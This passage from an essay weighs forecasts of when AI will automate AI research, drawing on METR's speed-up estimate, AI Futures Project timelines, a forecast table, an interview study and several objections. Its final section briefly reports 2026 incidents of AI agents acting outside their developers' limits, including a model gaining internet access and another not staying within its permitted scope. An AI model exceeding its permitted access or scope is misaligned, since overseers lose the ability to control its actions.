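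This differs from the public index, which had shown no recent speed-up. METR's data included unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment, thezvi says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos.

The headline figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish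 defended the redactions because they kept a roadmap from competitors. He added that METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Under the three conversions in the earlier table of staff productivity, a 12-fold gain would mean a pace of 1.6, 2.3 or 2.9 times normal. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 that METR measured, AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times normal, close to the lowest of the three. So either the staff overestimate their gains or Anthropic was right that large gains in productivity add relatively little to progress.

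Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also estimate a speed-up of 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's response five days later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace even the best human research staff, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

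They based this view on several estimates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gives late 2027, and self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. The runs of their main model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up today have a median of February 2027.

This agreement is also weaker than it looks, because several of the methods draw on one company's data and the last takes METR's estimate as given. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI again causes 80% of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.3, and the case for 2027 is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher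 in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

Forecasters can also count the same speed-up twice. METR's 89-day trend already includes whatever help AI gave researchers up to early 2026, so a forecaster who halves the 89 days on the grounds that progress has doubled in speed will get a date that is too early.

### Current forecasts and their definitions

Anthropic has officially predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction testable and argues that it is unlikely to come true. The table also includes three sources that rely on many people's judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website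 that combines its users' forecasts, and the table gives their combined forecast as of July 2026. AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey of AI academics mentioned earlier.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to exist | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | 2026 at the earliest | Powerful AI | Earliest date |
| Anthropic | Early 2027 | Powerful AI | Prediction |
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely, without a deliberate slowdown |
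| AI Futures Project | Before 2028 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance, same condition |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | AI researcher working under human supervision | Target |
| Chan and colleagues | Mid-2028 | AI that completes months-long AI research projects | Tentative extrapolation |
| Metaculus | August 2028 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of mostly text-based tests | Crowd forecast |
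| METR's simpler model | About 2032 | AI that does 99% of AI research | Model output |
| Metaculus | October 2032 | General AI that can also assemble a model car | Crowd forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians, if it arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2047 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Survey median |
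| AI Impacts | 2116 | Machines that can fully automate every occupation | Survey median |

Comparing dates from the same people shows how much of the spread comes from definitions. Metaculus users' dates for their two systems are four years apart, and the academics' dates for two milestones that sound almost the same are 69 years apart. For AI research alone, most dates in the table fall between 2027 and 2032. The later dates are mostly for definitions that cover every occupation.

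Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ, though. The AI Futures Project's second milestone is about as demanding as the Forecasting Research Institute's, yet the project thinks its milestone might well be reached before 2028, while the median expert in the institute's survey gives 2050. A little of that gap comes from the project's assumption that nobody slows development, and some may come from the institute running its survey in April and May, before METR's assessment. Most of it seems to come from disagreement about how far current trends will go.

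### An interview study of AI researchers

Surveys collect forecast dates but seldom the reasons for them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

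Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

Participants' views differed mainly by employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to the threshold through gradual improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would need new ideas. Company researchers said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors. Some company researchers pointed out that believers tend to leave academia for the companies, so working there may not be what convinced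 them.

Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change the field, because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. The student still expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways to train models within a year or two. The academics' doubts were therefore often about whether AI could produce field-changing ideas, and less about whether it would soon be useful in research.

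One company researcher planned around the time horizon doubling every four months, and guessed that it would take another five doublings to reach 40 hours. At that rate, the horizon would have been about five hours in spring 2026, but METR measured at least 16 hours then. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which accounts for part of the difference but probably not most of it.

Many participants also expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves. In their summary, Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 expected this, but in their results they report half of the 20 who took a clear position. If companies do this, outsiders who judge by public models may not notice that a system has met the threshold until months later.

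The study can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Of the 182 people invited, 25 accepted, and many of those came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. One person developed the categories, and an AI model sorted the interviews into the main ones. The interviews also took place before the use of agents rose sharply in 2026.

### Objections to an early date

Dwarkesh Patel became known for arguing that AI models can't learn on the job the way a human employee does over months of feedback. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised the same problem on Patel's podcast when he put AGI about a decade away. This is a serious obstacle for a worker that must handle month-long projects. But if AI companies can train a better model every few months, some of the learning can happen between models. METR also measured a speed-up from AI workers that still can't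 learn on the job. thezvi lists Patel among those who revised their timelines after METR's assessment, which appeared after Karpathy made his estimate.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He argues that they learn from text and don't understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. Current systems' poor results on simulated robot tasks support his argument, but they are much weaker evidence about AI research, which happens on computers. Even if language models never match people in general, they might automate enough research to find an approach that does.

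Gary Marcus objects that AI systems are unreliable. He hadn't changed his mind by September 2026, when he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. The evidence for unreliability is strong. In the extrapolation above, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays a date by six to 13 months. With the type of curve METR uses, requiring 99% would delay it by between 19 months and three and a half years. These delays are long, but they would rule out an early date only if reliability stopped improving.

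In a 2026 series on AI and compute, Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that recent gains have depended on rapid growth in training compute and on models that reason at length, which are expensive to run, and that companies can't keep multiplying their spending. METR researchers have modelled how slower compute growth would delay longer time horizons.

On the figures used earlier, growth in training compute adds 9 to 10 points a year to Epoch AI's index, and software adds about 7. If compute stopped growing and nothing else changed, the index would rise less than half as fast. If AI workers also doubled the pace of software progress, software alone would add about 14 points a year, slightly less than the 16 to 17 that compute and software now add together. That assumes software progress doesn't need more compute, and it may well need it. I find Ord's objection the hardest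 of these to dismiss, and because he has given a date, we should be able to test it within a year or two.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and reorganise around it. The slow spread of electricity fits their argument, as does the limited economic effect of models that already matched professionals on some tasks. However, an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers to adopt it. Anthropic was doing this with unreleased models in 2026. Slow adoption is therefore only weak evidence that automating AI research will take a long time, though it is a good reason to expect a late date for automating every occupation.

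### How earlier forecasts have done

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. With about a month of 2026 left, no system comes close to meeting all his conditions. This doesn't prove him wrong, because he gave 2026 as the earliest date, but anyone who took it as his central forecast expected powerful AI too soon. Anthropic's prediction of early 2027 is a better test, and we can soon check it.

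The AI 2027 scenario has a more mixed record. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later noted in *AI 2027* that, when they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and their median estimates were somewhat later. In August 2026, the project judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

An average like this depends on which measures it includes. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected to an earlier score of 65% because it mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The project had put progress at only 17% of what it had predicted for how much AI speeds up research, the measure closest to the compression claim. Someone replying there pointed out that revenue has since exceeded what the scenario predicted.

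By November the project put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Research may have accelerated that much within months, but such a quick move from far behind to ahead is also a reason to suspect that nobody could measure the speed-up well.

The project's forecast dates have moved both later and earlier. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the project's earlier model gave December 2028, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Because forecasts can shift by a year or more in a quarter, they are best quoted with the month they were made.

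Other experts have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who studies this question full-time, expected AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Redwood Research's post on easily checked software tasks says its writer had expected AI's time horizons on them to be about four times as long as METR's, but found they were about 20 times as long.

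Forecasters have tended to underestimate scores on tasks that a program can check, and some have expected complete, dependable workers too soon. A forecast for such a worker should therefore tend to be later than one based on benchmarks. METR's finding could be the first sign that the two timelines are converging, although its measure of progress is an index of benchmarks.

### Deliberate delay

A system can also arrive late because people decide to wait. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and has left others to estimate the chance of a slowdown. A real-world forecast has to account for that chance. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall probability is 45% (0.60 × 0.75).

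Several slowdowns happened in 2026 after AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had set. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and banned internet access (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

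The two training pauses add up to 25 days, less than a third of the doubling time at METR's fast rate. They barely change any date in the tables above. Delaying a release affects the compression claim even less, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

A coordinated slowdown could matter much more. In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading companies to slow down together. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. METR's assessment, which covers August to October, found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their old pace. Lifland and colleagues forecast 2027, but they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would make that forecast wrong.
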